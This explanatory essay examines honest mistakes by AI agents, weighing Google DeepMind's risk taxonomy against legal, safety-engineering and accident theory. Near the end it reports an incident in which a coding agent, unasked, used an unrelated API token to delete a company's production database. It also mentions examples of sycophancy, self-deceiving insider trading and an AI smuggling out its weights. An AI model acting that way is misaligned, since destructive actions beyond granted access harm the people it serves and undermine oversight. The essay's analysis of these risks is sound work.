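# Honest mistakes by capable AI agents with high-stakes authority

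## What counts as an honest mistake

An honest mistake by an AI agent is a harmful action that the agent takes in pursuit of its intended goal, without knowing that the action will cause the harm. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, sending orders or changing settings.) Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power outage that nobody asked for and that does not serve the agent's goal.

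In their paper on how Google DeepMind means to prevent the gravest harms from very capable AI, Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI can do harm into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards.

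Shah and colleagues separated the four areas by remedy. A developer deals with a hostile user by restricting access, with a hostile AI system by training and containing it better, and with an uninformed AI system mostly by ordinary engineering. Shah and colleagues do not claim that the four areas cover everything, and the areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

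Their full definition of a mistake has three parts. The AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The user neither asked for nor intended those consequences, which excludes misuse. The sequence of outputs is short enough that the social and technical setting stays roughly constant while the system produces them.

The last condition separates honest mistakes from structural risks. An agent that overloads a power line this afternoon makes a mistake. If agents at a dozen utilities trim the maintenance budget slightly every year for a decade, until lines begin to fail, the outcome belongs under structural risks because people had years to notice the trend and reverse it. This is true even though each cut may look sensible and no agent knew it was doing harm.

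### What it means for a model to know

The definition depends on the word "know", which is awkward to apply to software. Shah and colleagues replace it with a test of whether the reason for a harmful output is intrinsic or extrinsic. An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside environment. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse, while harm that happens for an extrinsic reason is a mistake.

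Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a factor from a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). A factor counts as intrinsic if a probe could detect it this way. In that sense the system "knows" about the factor, even if it cannot put the reason into words.

Shah and colleagues illustrate an extrinsic reason with a joke about death. The joke would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI system. Inspecting the model would not reveal the funeral. The worn transmission line is a similar case if its condition appears nowhere in the data the agent receives. Another similar but more alarming case, which they borrow from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is one in which someone asks an AI system to design a new compound, and the compound turns out to have destructive properties, like those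 of the novel's "ice-nine", that the system had no information about.

Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment aims for an overseer who knows everything the system knew when it produced an output. Such an overseer could in principle rule out misalignment by examining the model alone, but could still approve the order that burns out the line, because the missing fact was never in the model. Someone has to check the grid itself to find this kind of mistake in advance.

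The test also makes the category narrower than the everyday word. Shah and colleagues place several things on the misalignment side that most people would call errors:

- A system that helps decide on loans rejects applicants from minority groups disproportionately, because some part of the model shifts its evaluation according to the applicant's group.
- An assistant judges an argument to be good because the user likes it. In one experiment that they cite, the model's verdict matched the user's stated view 80% of the time.
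- A stock-trading system, rewarded in training for making money and penalised only when caught at insider trading, comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate.

These systems' mistakes count as honest because in each case the cause lies in the training or in what the training produced. The systems don't have to be able to report what is wrong with them.

The line between mistakes and misalignment is less clear than the funeral joke suggests. Shah and colleagues give a present-day example of a mistake, in which an AI system missed a piece of sarcasm and passed on as serious advice a suggestion to add glue to make cheese stick to pizza. They also write that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or of information. A lack of information is plainly outside the model, but a lack of capability is a fact about the model, much as a bias is. If the activations contained some sign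 of the sarcasm and the answer didn't reflect it, the test as written would seem to classify the glue advice as misalignment rather than a mistake, at least if the designers would object, as they surely would. Counting an agent's failures on a benchmark without looking inside the model therefore combines mistakes with misalignment.

In the plain sense, an agent makes an honest mistake when it pursues an intended goal without knowing about the harm. That sense is somewhat wider here. For example, an agent whose training left it too sure of its estimates might load a power line in the firm but false belief that the line will hold. A probe might well detect the overconfidence, but the agent is still trying to keep the power on.

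### Recklessness and negligence

Criminal law has studied the difference between not knowing and not caring for longer than computer science has. The usual American reference is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, England (2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence. The section defines four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

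A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. The two lower states, recklessness and negligence, concern risk. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware, and the failure to see it departs grossly from a reasonable person's care.

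In the grid example, a reckless agent registers the danger, say by noting in its written reasoning that the line is overdue for inspection, and sends the current through anyway without a good enough reason. That is not an honest mistake. A negligent agent never registers the danger, though any competent operator would have checked the maintenance log, which was one query away. Its mistake is honest, though the agent is at fault. If no log existed and no careful operator could have found out, the mistake is both honest and faultless.

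One difficult case falls between recklessness and a bad estimate. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a category that some legal systems call conscious negligence, in which a person foresees the harm but believes it will not happen. Under a related provision of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. An overconfident agent fits the description of conscious negligence fairly well. It can mention the worn line, dismiss the worry and proceed. Whether to call that recklessness or a bad estimate depends on how far the agent really believed the harm would not happen.

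It is unclear how far the legal terms apply to AI agents. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out that nobody has settled what a mental state means for a model, or whether a court should examine the model's state or that of the person who handed it the decision. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) splits the test for recklessness into a subjective half (whether the actor was aware of the risk) and an objective half (whether the risk was unacceptable by an outside benchmark), and leaves open which standard suits an algorithm. Evidence for the subjective half can at least be collected from the agent's inputs, its written reasoning and perhaps its activations. The objective half is harder to apply because a reasonable person's care is a poor guide to what an agent should check when it can read ten thousand log entries in the time a person takes to open one.

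The people around the agent have ordinary mental states, which can differ from whatever mental state one attributes to the agent. According to *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a company is reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable, or deploys one for high-stakes use without any validation procedure. Negligence is harder to attribute to a user, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt and the user cannot foresee them all, though this excuse weakens as agents' failings become common knowledge. So when an agent burns out a power line, it can have made an honest mistake even if the utility was reckless to install it.

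### Why arguments about power-seeking leave mistakes out

Carlsmith (2021) uses "misalignment" differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with an AI system's objectives. In his example, a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudges whether a share will rise or fall. If the system was trying to make money, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned, because the fault lay in its competence. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, and is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

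Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to decide whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else. He notes that in his own example, given the trading system's false beliefs, its owner would have done better if it had been trying to lose money. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a false belief that training put into a model as an intrinsic reason, so the resulting harm can count as misalignment, whereas Carlsmith treats it as a matter of competence so long as the objective was sound. He also points out that there will always be physically possible situations in which a system that is fully aligned in his sense makes a mistake or is deceived, with catastrophic results.

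His argument nonetheless has no place for such errors. It runs in six steps, all dated to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. Strong incentives to build them exist.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
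4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The third and fourth steps specify that the power-seeking comes from problems with the systems' objectives, so they exclude an agent that has the right objective but gets a fact wrong. Carlsmith's estimate for all the steps together, about 5% in 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, therefore doesn't show whether the danger from mistakes is large or small.

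He explains the omission by contrasting power-seeking systems with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which cause passive damage. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking system would. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist attempts to stop it. It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

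This seems right for most errors, but it depends on the agent's existing power being modest and on people having time to step in. Wide authority, meaning that the agent can take many kinds of action without a person's approval, weakens the limit on harm. If an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo its effects, there can be nothing left to stop by the time people step in. An agent can have wide authority and the ability to take irreversible actions without having sought either, because its operators gave it both.

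### The power line in four versions

The same physical event, an overloaded line and an outage, can fall into different areas depending on what led to it.

| Version | What led to the overload | Risk area | Nearest legal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The maintenance record never reached the agent | Mistake | Negligence at most |
| Aware of a risk | The agent registered that the line might fail and went ahead | Misalignment, if the designers would not endorse the gamble | Recklessness |
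| Another goal | Training left the agent with the goal of cutting running costs, and it burned out the line knowingly to save money | Misalignment | Knowledge |
| Saboteur | A user ordered the overload to cause an outage | Misuse | Purpose, on the user's part |

The second version is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's scheme has no separate area for recklessness, and an agent that sees a one-in-five chance of failure does not know that the line will fail. But the agent's awareness of the risk and the low weight it gave that risk are both part of the system, so the test of intrinsic reasons points to misalignment. It would not if the designers would have endorsed the choice. For example, if a hospital were about to lose power and the ageing line were the only way to supply it, an operator could reasonably accept the risk, and under the *Model Penal Code* a justified risk is not reckless.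 For Carlsmith, the answer would depend on why the agent took the risk. The fault would lie in its objectives if it cared too little about the line, or in its competence if it cared enough but misjudged the odds.

The definition of a mistake mentions the user because a user can deliberately cause harm by deceiving the agent. Suppose the saboteur doesn't openly order an outage but falsely tells the agent that engineers repaired the line last week. The agent then acts in ignorance and in pursuit of its proper goal, as in the first version. The harm is still misuse because the user intended it, and the useful remedy is to control who can give the agent information.

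All four versions look the same from the control room. To tell them apart, investigators would have to establish which records the agent received, what its reasoning contained and who instructed it. The repair depends on what they find, since supplying the maintenance log would fix the first version but not the third.

### Large accidents and severe harm

Whether an event was a mistake is separate from how bad it was. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They set no exact threshold and say that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide it. They place existential catastrophe clearly above the threshold and any harm that happens regularly below it. They give a fatal crash of a self-driving car as an example of harm below the threshold, because cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time.

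Power cuts happen regularly too, so the outage in the paper's own example would fall short of severe harm. Even a much worse outage, one that blacked out a large city for a day, cost billions of dollars and killed people who depended on medical equipment at home, would probably count as a large accident rather than severe harm. A failure that left much of a continent without electricity for months would have a far stronger claim to be severe, but the paper gives little guidance on cases between these two. Read literally, the appeal to regularity would also let a new kind of disaster stop counting as severe once AI agents had caused it often enough.

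Google DeepMind concludes, mainly from the record of ordinary safety engineering, that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. The bar for "severe" is high enough that this conclusion could be correct even if agents' honest mistakes caused large accidents every year.

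## The argument that safety engineering is enough

Google DeepMind's case for setting mistakes aside takes up only a few paragraphs of a 145-page paper. In it, Shah and colleagues write that it appears "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm". They expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as AI systems act more in the real world. But they consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of their research plan.

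Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Wherever people already defend against adversaries, the same defences should be enough to stop accidents.
2. Safety engineering, such as careful testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and it should work about as well on AI mistakes.
3. In few settings could a small number of actions cause severe harm when nobody means any harm, so society could simply ban AI systems from those settings.
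4. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so more capable AI systems will make fewer of them.

They attach a condition: the risk stays low "as long as we continue to apply" the usual precautions to AI systems too.

All four premises are empirical, but the support for them is uneven. The one about adversaries seems almost a matter of logic, since a safeguard that stops a saboteur from sending the most damaging command should also stop an agent that sends it by accident, but this holds only for safeguards that block the command itself. Passwords and background checks keep hostile people out, but an agent at work already has access and valid credentials. Shah and colleagues note, in their discussion of misuse, that society prevents deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unappealing, for example through the threat of prison. The second method doesn't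 work on honest mistakes, because a threat can't deter an agent that doesn't know it is about to do harm.

The premise about human mistakes is the best supported of the four because it has a historical record behind it. Shah and colleagues concede that the record looks good partly because severe harm is a high bar. The premise also includes a prediction that what worked on people will work on AI systems, and no record can settle that yet. It is in some tension with another part of their paper, where they say that severe risks need a different approach from most risks because waiting to observe them is too dangerous. Safety engineers have learned a great deal by investigating accidents, and that method requires the accidents to happen first.

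Listing the dangerous settings would test the claim that they are rare. Shah and colleagues don't attempt a list, but they mention one such setting, the decision to use nuclear weapons, over which American and Chinese leaders have affirmed the need for human control. Whether a setting is dangerous depends partly on how much authority its operators give to a single agent, and operators can quickly change that.

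Measured error rates can show whether more capable models make fewer mistakes, but not how much damage each remaining mistake does. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that more powerful technology magnifies design errors and human failures. People are also likely to give a more capable agent more authority. And even a very capable agent won't know that a power line is worn if nobody recorded the wear.

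Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, broadly accepts the argument about mistakes in *On Google's Safety Plan*, his commentary on the paper. He reasons that without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI system's to fix mistakes like any other problem. This seems right for mistakes that people survive and can study, but it is less reassuring about a first mistake that nobody can undo. He also thinks the scheme omits cases where a person gives a sincere but misguided order and the AI system carries it out faithfully. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, such a case would probably still be a mistake if the system didn't foresee the harm either, because the person asked for the action and not for its consequences.

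Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. They think severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in military applications, where the stakes are extreme and there is competitive pressure to deploy AI despite the risks, and in research that produces a harmful technology, such as mirror life.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to flip all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

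Researchers had reasons to build mirror bacteria. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules much more slowly than ordinary ones, so such molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might help to manufacture them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, 38 researchers including Adamala and Agashe explain why they now think nobody should build such an organism.

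The immune system recognises invaders largely through molecules whose shapes fit together, and a reversed molecule fits badly. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise a threat, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get in through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked.

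Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria might still find enough food, because some nutrients have no handedness and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out an organism that spreads through many ecosystems and fatally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

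Scientists who warn against creating mirror bacteria don't trust containment. Biologists could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error could undo that dependence, and someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards once a contained version existed. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

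Before this warning, a few people had raised the danger of mirror bacteria, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly. Most of the 38 at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had the long-term goal of creating them. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala herself had worked toward mirror cells. The group changed its mind after bringing together synthetic biologists, immunologists, plant physiologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists.

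An AI research system could miss this kind of danger much as the people did. Suppose a company asks a research agent to find a cheap way to make long-lasting protein drugs, and the agent proposes using a mirror bacterium to produce them, which serves the company's goal. Before December 2024, an agent searching the literature for hazards would have found a few warnings but no thorough analysis. The relevant facts were scattered across several fields, and someone had to ask what they implied together.

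A capable AI system might be better than people at exactly this, since it can read immunology and microbial ecology as easily as synthetic biology. But it would have to look. An agent that treats immune evasion as a useful property of a drug could stop there. (If the model did contain all the facts, the test of intrinsic reasons from Shah and colleagues becomes awkward, because the system could in principle have predicted the harm. They nonetheless treat mirror life as a possible mistake.)

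Standard safety engineering is also weak for self-replicating organisms. Engineers usually test a product in a safe setting, fix what fails and release it in stages, but such an organism might escape during the test.

The mirror life case has gone well so far because scientists noticed the danger in time. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, put the creation of mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away, and Adamala and colleagues stress that it would take large investments and major technical advances. People had time to think because the research was slow and expensive, but Shah and colleagues expect AI to make research faster. They cite a system that identified 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials, and discuss AI systems that could design experiments and run them with robots. No committee could give each of hundreds of thousands of candidates the scrutiny that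 38 scientists gave to mirror life. Nearly all the candidates will need very little scrutiny, but someone or something has to pick out the few that need more. The consequences of missing a danger also depend on who acts on the proposal. An agent that only suggests a compound leaves a chemist to decide whether to make it, but an agent that controls a robotic laboratory might make it without a chemist's decision.

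The possibility came up in Filan (2025), *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors. Daniel Filan pointed out that some drugs stopped working because of a process similar to, though far milder than, that of ice-nine, the fictional form of water that freezes whatever water it touches. He asked whether Google DeepMind's defences against misuse assume that developers already know which dangers to look for. Albanie agreed that the defences rest on explicit threat modelling, so developers have to keep scanning for new risks, and he accepted that more capable models may reveal many "unknown unknowns". In a mistake of the mirror-life kind, neither the user nor the agent would know there was something dangerous to find, whereas an attacker misusing a model at least knows that much.

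### Normal accidents

Shah and colleagues present dangerous research and war as exceptions to a rule that holds in ordinary industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow questioned that rule long before there were AI agents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. Such systems have two properties:

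- *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see or understand while events unfold.
- *Tight coupling* means that one event leads directly to the next with little slack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) spells out the slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for people to intervene.

A "normal" accident in this sense is one that the system's design makes unavoidable sooner or later, even if it is rare. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) contrasts it with an ordinary component failure, in which a part breaks and operators can follow what happened. In a normal accident, several small events combine into something they cannot understand. Perrow's theory also implies that reorganising a plant won't easily help, because decentralising control loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

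Applied to agents, the theory directs attention to combinations of events rather than single errors. Suppose one agent reduces the load on a power line because a faulty sensor shows it overheating. A neighbouring utility's agent responds to the change in flow by moving its own load onto a second line, and an automatic protection device then disconnects that line. Each agent's action could be sensible given the information it had. Shah and colleagues ask whether a mistake by itself could cause severe harm, which leaves out normal accidents because they always involve a combination of events.

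Shah and colleagues' categories have no obvious place for a fast accident that no single agent caused. Like a structural risk, it might not be prevented by fixing one system. But structural risks leave people time to respond, whereas a cascade among several agents could be over in seconds. Shah and colleagues set aside both structural risks and mistakes, for different reasons, and neither reason fully applies to this kind of accident.

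Matthijs Maas made the fullest case for applying Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He thinks many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. The models are opaque, and when something goes wrong it can be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker was the cause. They also act so quickly that a person watching may be unable to stop an error in time. Developers and operators have aims besides safety, such as meeting a deadline, and may keep quiet about small anomalies.

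Maas also argues that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. A monitor or an automatic shutdown is another part that can fail silently or react unexpectedly, and people who trust it may take more risks. This directly challenges the idea that engineers can make an agent safe by adding precautions. He adds that an opaque system may produce few recognisable near misses, so its operators lose an important source of warnings.

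Maas thinks the danger varies by setting. It is lower where a human organisation has to act on the AI system's output and has time to spot errors, as with advice on criminal sentences. It is also lower where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and will share lessons, as in healthcare, transport and much infrastructure. Competition removes both protections. Maas's view of military use is therefore close to that of Shah and colleagues, though he adds cyberspace and is more pessimistic about AI in general.

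Maas wrote before language models could act as agents, and argued mostly by analogy with older technology. More recent work partly supports his argument. *EAIR* (2026), on AI agents that work together inside companies, cites a study that catalogued fifteen risks from interactions between agents, including conformity and undue deference to authority. The study found that these risks arise with non-trivial frequency and that safeguards on individual agents do not prevent them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that agents that are too similar and too closely connected may amplify each other's errors. These findings support the mechanism, but none involves harm on anything like the scale that Shah and colleagues have in mind.

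It is also hard to say which accidents the theory explains. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow later concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Chernobyl explosion all came from serious management failures rather than inevitably from the technology. Maas, however, lists Challenger among the accidents that people have explained with the theory. If some of the worst industrial disasters were avoidable, the theory gives less reason to expect unavoidable ones of that size.

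Perrow's theory also doesn't imply that accidents will be severe in Google DeepMind's sense. Three Mile Island, the accident that prompted the theory, destroyed a reactor core but released little radiation because the containment building held. One can accept Perrow's account of the reactor and still agree with Shah and colleagues that severe harm is unlikely. His theory conflicts more sharply with their view on large accidents, since it implies that some are bound to happen eventually wherever agents run complex, tightly coupled systems.

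### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied the organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids. These seemed to contradict Perrow because they have remarkably few serious accidents despite their complex and tightly coupled technology. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and looked for what they had in common. Staff in these organisations worry constantly about what could fail, treat small anomalies as possible signs of a larger problem, and distrust simple explanations. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

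This research supports Google DeepMind's premise about human mistakes, since it suggests that good practice can keep accidents rare even in the systems where Perrow thought they were inevitable. But it also attributes the good record to the continuous effort of particular organisations, so it doesn't show that a new operator will match that record by following standard procedures.

Dietterich applied the idea to AI, arguing that the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation whenever an error could be catastrophic. On this account, the same agent could be safe at one utility and dangerous at another, depending, for example, on whether an engineer notices a slight, week-long drift in its load forecasts and investigates before it damages equipment or causes a blackout.

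Organisations may not be able to keep up these habits once agents do most of the work. The habits developed among people who knew their equipment through long experience. An agent that handles thousands of routine decisions without incident gives its supervisors little practice at dealing with problems and many reasons to relax. Operators may also replace its model several times a year, and experience with the old version may not carry over to the new one. If Maas is right that AI systems give few recognisable near misses, even a watchful organisation would have fewer warnings to learn from. The agent could make up for some of this, but only if it reports its doubts and hands over decisions when it should.

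### Leveson's approach

Shah and colleagues cite work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to support their claim that safety engineering significantly reduces severe risks. But Leveson criticizes much traditional safety engineering. Traditional methods look for parts that might fail. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier report led by Google DeepMind, calls one of them, failure mode and effects analysis, a fairly reductive, divide-and-conquer approach. Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure of control over the whole system, which can happen even if every part works as its designers intended.

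Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, and it has four steps. Here is how it might go for the agent that runs a power grid:

1. *Define the losses to prevent.* The loss is a blackout, and the hazard is a line that carries more current than it can bear.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The agent sends commands to the switches and receives meter readings back. Human operators supervise the agent.
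3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to hold it for too long or too short a time. Raising the load is unsafe when the line needs maintenance.
4. *Work out how each unsafe action could happen.* The agent might raise the load because no channel carries maintenance records to it, so it believes the line is sound.

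An engineer can find this flaw on paper before any agent makes the mistake. Neither a check for broken parts nor a test in a simulator where every line is in good condition would reveal it. STPA is therefore well suited to honest mistakes, which often happen because the agent is wrong about the state of the system.

According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Leveson and her co-author John Thomas say that STPA finds software-related scenarios that traditional methods tend to miss. The claim deserves some caution because they developed the approach. People have begun to try STPA on AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. It found hazards that can occur without anything breaking, including a report being emailed with unresolved errors and two documents coming from different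 versions of the model without anyone noticing.

Leveson's approach is more hopeful than Perrow's theory because it treats accidents in complex systems as preventable by design. But it implies that some standard practices would miss an agent's typical mistake, and that engineers have to redo the analysis whenever an operator gives the agent a new tool or data source. It therefore does not support the premise that standard practices will work about as well on AI systems as on people. It also offers little help with mirror life, because analysts can only design controls against losses they have thought of.

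### Whether developers apply the practices

The argument from safety engineering depends on people continuing to apply its practices to AI, and they may not be doing so now. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that the leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He tried STPA, one such method, on a published scenario for controlling an untrusted AI system and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The companies may do more in private than they publish. His observation also covers only developers, and an electricity company that installs an agent would bring its own engineers and regulators.

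The condition may not hold everywhere, for economic reasons. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that AI developers tend to underinvest in safety because they are racing each other and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm their systems cause. Shah and colleagues invoke competitive pressure mainly to explain why military use is an exception. If Kolt is right, ordinary commerce is subject to a weaker version of the same pressure.

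Even a willing company may find that its existing safety methods suit agents poorly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that agents built on language models are harder to manage than rule-based software because they combine an unpredictable model with the compounding effects of autonomous decisions. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could learn to foresee it currently have the least incentive to try. An experienced foreman knows roughly how a tired electrician might slip up and designs the work accordingly, but nobody yet has comparable experience with agents.

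Practices can also erode after a good start. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers this as a complement to Perrow's explanation of Three Mile Island. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open, but the plant had had minor anomalies for years, and its staff had handled each one with an improvised workaround that gradually became routine. By 1979 actual practice differed so much from the written procedures that the operators could not recognise what was happening. The same could happen at a utility if its engineers at first approved each change an agent made to the grid, then approved changes in batches because the agent was nearly always right, and eventually stopped reading the batches.

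## How an agent with the right goal takes the wrong action

An agent that pursues its intended goal can still do harm if it lacks a fact it needs, is wrong about which system it is working on, or loses sight of the larger task. It can also do harm by relying on an assumption it never checked, or by following an instruction whose author never stated the limits. Most of the accidents described below had more than one of these causes.

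### Facts that never reach the agent

Shah and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors and nurses often tell each other key facts about a patient without entering them in the digital record. An agent that reads only the record could make a poor decision that anyone on the ward would have questioned. Even a very capable agent would have to suspect that information was missing and ask for it.

Other facts go unrecorded because everyone at work already knows them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the cloud company Railway, Abdelwahab gives the example of production (the live system that customers use) and staging (a copy for trying out changes). Engineers know that the difference matters even where the software treats the two alike. An agent may not know this, or may know it but be wrong about which one it is working on.

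Mistaking one environment for another is particularly dangerous because it changes what every later action does. Clearing a test database is routine, but the same command in production can stop a business. The agent's reasoning can also look sound at every step, since each step would be right in the environment the agent believes it is in.

### Subtasks, assumptions and unstated limits

Agents often split a large job into subtasks, and split some of those again. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent working on a deeply nested subtask may not know the goals and constraints of the whole job. For example, an agent told only to free up disk space might delete logs that the larger task required it to keep. Information can also get lost when results are passed back. The agent that assembles the results may not know how the others produced them, and may use them wrongly. Shah and colleagues compare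 this loss of information to the Challenger disaster, in which senior managers did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

Errors also accumulate over time. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step builds the following steps on it, until it may be working from many inferences that it has never checked against the real system. Even five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true have only about a 59% chance of all being true. An agent usually makes such assumptions without stating them, so it leaves no record of what it didn't know and gives nobody an occasion to correct it.

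Some of the gaps are in the instruction itself. A manager who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" has not said which Sarah, how much or why, and an agent that supplies those details is making the manager's decision. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite two failures described by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a single record and the agent deletes the whole database table. In the other, someone asks a human-resources agent for advice on managing an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. People often leave such limits unstated because a human colleague would assume them.

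Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that training and testing discourage agents from stopping to ask when they are in doubt. The people who rate models' answers during training tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task. Tests of agents often check only the end result. AgentBench, for example, grades a database task by comparing the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looks it up. According to another study they cite, graders of web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. These examples show that agents have an incentive to guess, but not how much that incentive contributed to any particular accident.

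### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published an account about 30 hours later. He gives this sequence of events:

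1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.
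4. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, guessing (by its own later account) that this would affect only staging. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and the backups went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

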